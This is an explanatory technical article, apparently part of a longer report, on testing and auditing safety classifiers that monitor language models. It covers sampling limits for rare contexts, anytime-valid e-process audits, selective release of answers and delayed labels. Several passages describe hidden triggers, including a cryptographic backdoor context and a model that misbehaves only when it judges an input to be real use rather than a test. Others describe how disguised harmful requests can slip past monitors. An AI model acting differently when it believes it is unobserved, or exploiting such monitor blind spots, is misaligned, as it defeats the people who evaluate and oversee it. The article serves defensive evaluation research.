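A model that behaves well in tests makes the classifier that monitors it harder to test. The developer gets few examples of real misbehaviour and has to invent some, and these may differ from how the model would misbehave in deployment.

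### What carries over to classifiers

The forecasts concern the behaviour of whole models, and automated graders supplied both the forecasts and the outcomes. If a grader overlooks some kind of misbehaviour, the forecast and the measured rate are both too low but can still agree. False alarms can be just as misleading when misbehaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would produce ten false cases per 100,000, about twice the measured rate for extremism in GPT-5.4.

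A classifier is easier to simulate than a model that uses tools because the developer can run it on recorded traffic, which should remove most of the environment error. But if the classifier checks a language model's answers, a new model will produce different ones. Deployment simulation can generate those answers in advance. People can then label a random sample of them and calculate the classifier's error as in any held-out test. For a reward model, labels on the new policy's answers serve the same purpose, as described two sections earlier.

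This gives a guarantee for the simulated distribution. Extending it to the real distribution requires a limit on how much the two differ, and good forecasts for three past releases don't prove such a limit for the next one.

### Contexts too rare for the test

Even a perfect random sample can miss rare situations. If a context occurs once in a million inputs, the chance that it is absent from 100,000 test inputs is

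(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 90%

The developer would need about 3 million inputs to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. For rare but severe risks, OpenAI therefore recommends traditional tests, in which people deliberately create the dangerous situation.

That only works if someone thinks of the situation. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that fail only in a hidden context, which is rare in the test and common in deployment. For example, a self-driving car might be tested with almost no snow and then driven in a snowy region.

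Suppose the context makes up one in a million test inputs but 1% of deployment inputs. One model is safe, and another fails whenever the context appears, so their failure rates in deployment are 0% and 1%. In 90% of tests with 100,000 inputs, the context never appears and both models give the same answers. Whatever failure rate the tester then reports, the errors for the two models add up to at least one percentage point. Across all tests, the two average errors therefore add up to at least 0.9 points, so at least one of them is 0.45 points or more, however the tester analyzes the answers.

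Srivastava's theorem gives a lower limit of the same form. If the context has a share r of test inputs and s of deployment inputs, and the tester draws m inputs, the worst-case average error is at least

(s/4) · (1 − r)^m

This is 0.23 points in the example, half the limit from the direct argument.

The theory also covers testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. If the hidden contexts are scattered at random, no strategy is better than guessing at finding one, and 100,000 attempts have at most a 10% chance of finding any. But contexts scattered like this will on average be just as rare in deployment. The resulting lower limit on the error, about 0.2 in a million, is too small to matter much.

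Srivastava uses cryptography to make a context that is common in deployment but impossible to find. The model misbehaves when the input contains the solution to a puzzle that only someone with a secret key can solve, and whoever controls deployment puts a solution in every input. Somebody would have to build this on purpose. Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst cases and that ordinary trained models need not behave this way.

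A more ordinary hidden context is an input that doesn't look like a test. GPT-5.2 itself classified about 1% or less of traditional test inputs this way, compared with about 95% of real conversations. A model that misbehaved only when it classified an input as real use would look safe in most small traditional tests.

A probe of the model's internal state might detect that the model has switched behaviour. But Srivastava's method for estimating risk from such probes needs samples from deployment, which a developer can collect only after release.

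### Evidence that stays valid at every look

Once the classifier is in use, the developer can sample the deployment distribution directly. But a monitoring team will want to check the results every day, and an ordinary significance test is valid for only one look. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

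An e-process avoids this. It is a running number E, never negative, that measures the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of E is at most 1 at whatever moment someone stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only the results so far. Ville's inequality then says that

Pr[ E ever reaches 1/α ] ≤ α

With α = 5%, the alarm level is 20. The betting test in the section on thresholds works the same way, with α = 10% and an alarm level of 10.

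Suppose a developer has claimed that a classifier's miss rate is at most 0.1% and wants an alarm if it has risen to 0.5%. Reviewers label a random sample of live traffic, and E starts at 1. Each harmful item in the sample multiplies E by the probability of the result at a miss rate of 0.5%, divided by its probability at 0.1%:

- A miss multiplies E by 0.005/0.001 = 5.
- A correct result multiplies E by 0.995/0.999 ≈ 0.996.

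If the true miss rate is 0.1%, the average factor is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 0.996 = 1, so E doesn't grow on average. If the classifier misses two of the first 50 harmful items, E is 5² × 0.996^48, or about 20.6, which triggers the alarm. The developer can check after every item and still has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm.

Larger faults trigger the alarm sooner. At a true miss rate of 0.5%, the alarm sounds after 740 to 1,140 harmful items on average. At 20%, it sounds after about 10. But if the miss rate has only doubled to 0.2%, correct results reduce E faster than misses raise it, and the alarm sounds less than half the time, even if the audit never ends.

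A long run of good results can also delay the alarm. After 1,000 harmful items without a miss, E has fallen to 0.018, and it then takes five misses in quick succession to reach 20. To deal with both problems, Zhou and colleagues replace the fixed alternative, here 0.5%, with an estimate from earlier results. They also start a new e-process at every item and add these processes together with weights that total 1, so recent failures count even after a long good period.

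### Renewing the guarantee

The same audit can produce evidence that the classifier is still good. To reject the hypothesis that its miss rate is at least 0.5%, the developer inverts the factors, so that each correct result multiplies the evidence by 1.004 and each miss divides it by 5. After 747 harmful items without a miss, the evidence reaches 20. An ordinary test with a fixed sample size would need 598 items. The audit needs more because it lets the developer look at the results at any time and continue after a miss.

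An audit renews the guarantee only for the period it covers, and only if the miss rate stayed roughly constant during that period. A classifier could catch all 747 items in an audit and start failing the next day. A current guarantee therefore requires continually collecting recent items, and the limit from the 3/n rule applies to each new sample.

### Searching for the weakest group

Random audits find few harmful items when harm is rare, so auditors often look where they expect failures. Zhou and colleagues examine what auditors can conclude from such a search. They can use it to test the claim that the system performs acceptably on every group that makes up at least, for example, 5% of inputs. They can't use it to estimate the average miss rate, because they chose difficult cases.

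In this method, the auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a random item from it and sees the result before choosing the next group. One e-process measures the evidence against the claim that no group falls below the required standard. A second measures the evidence against the auditor's claim that their search will find a bad group. The system fails the audit if the first e-process reaches 20 before the second does, and passes if the second reaches 20 first.

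Passing shows only that the auditor's search did not keep finding bad groups, which means little if the auditor is weak. In simulations where a bad group existed, auditors who sampled evenly across known groups often passed the system anyway. The researchers prove that, in the long run, passing does show that no bad group exists, provided the search is certain to find one if it does. They also prove that any method that rarely passes a bad system will also rarely pass a good one before using up its budget of items, which the auditor has to set in advance.

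An audit can detect a failing system quickly. In the simulations, an auditor who knew which group was bad needed only 15 to 25 items. Zhou and colleagues also audited a language model that extracts details such as housing problems from clinical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the required accuracy was 83%. For the worst category, the arithmetic used for the miss rate gives an average of 17 to 23 items, because with 42% errors, almost every other item supplies evidence of failure. But most items provide almost no information about whether a classifier misses 0.1% or 0.5% of harmful requests. And a test for groups that make up at least 5% of inputs doesn't by itself cover a dangerous kind of request that is rarer than that.

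### Releasing answers only after enough evidence

An e-process can also control what a system does while it runs. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider an organisation, such as a hospital, that keeps updating its own language model during use. The system releases an answer only if the model's confidence meets a threshold, and a program checks the answers, for instance for forbidden dosages. They aim to keep the share of released answers that fail the check below a limit α.

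They run one e-process for each of 15 thresholds to accumulate evidence that the threshold is safe. The system releases no answers until at least one threshold has enough evidence, then uses the most permissive threshold that does. After N released answers, the share of failures is at most α plus an allowance for changes in the model and a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this bound holds at all times simultaneously, whereas the adaptive conformal thresholds described earlier control only a long-run average.

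That margin is large at the start. With δ = 0.05 and the theorem's unspecified main constant set to 1, it is about 7 percentage points after 1,000 released answers and 0.7 after 100,000. A hospital that set a 5% limit would therefore be guaranteed only a failure rate below about 12% over its first thousand answers. By the paper's formula for updating the evidence, a threshold with a 5% limit also needs about 2,240 consecutive answers without a failure to get started.

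The proof assumes that less confident answers fail at least as often as more confident ones, and that the failure rate changes by only a limited amount between restarts of the e-processes. In Khosravi and Huo's experiments, their method was the only one of ten that both met its guarantee and continued to release answers in every setting.

The method also requires a verdict on every answer, including those the system withholds. If the verdict arrives before release, the organisation can withhold whatever fails, so the method is useful mainly when verdicts come later. For harmful content, no program can give a reliable verdict, so people would have to label the answers.

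### Late labels and late alarms

An e-process can't use an item until somebody knows its correct label. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait for labels the "blind period". For card fraud, it lasts days or weeks, until customers notice charges they didn't make. Solozobov simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days with about 590,000 transactions and monitored them with indicators that need no labels, such as shifts in the inputs.

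The indicators detected a change in the inputs every time. When the relationship between inputs and fraud changed but the inputs looked the same, they missed it, as would any method without labels. An attacker can exploit this by disguising harmful requests as ordinary ones. The indicators can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. The experiment used fraud data. For a safety classifier, the period without labels may never end on its own, because people who get harmful instructions past it have no reason to report this. Reviewers have to find those cases in a random sample that includes unflagged traffic.

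Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and reviewers label 10,000 random requests a day. On average, they see one harmful request a day. If the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the alarm takes at least two years on average to go off, and the classifier lets through about 370 harmful requests in that time.

If someone instead finds and shares a new way round the classifier, and the miss rate jumps to 20%, the alarm takes about ten days to go off when E is near 1. By then, about 200 harmful requests have got through. If each label takes another 30 days, 600 more get through before anyone knows, and more follow while the developer works on a remedy. Lowering the alarm level from 20 to 4 would halve the ten-day wait, because a single early miss would be enough to trigger the alarm, but the chance of a false alarm could then be as high as 25%.
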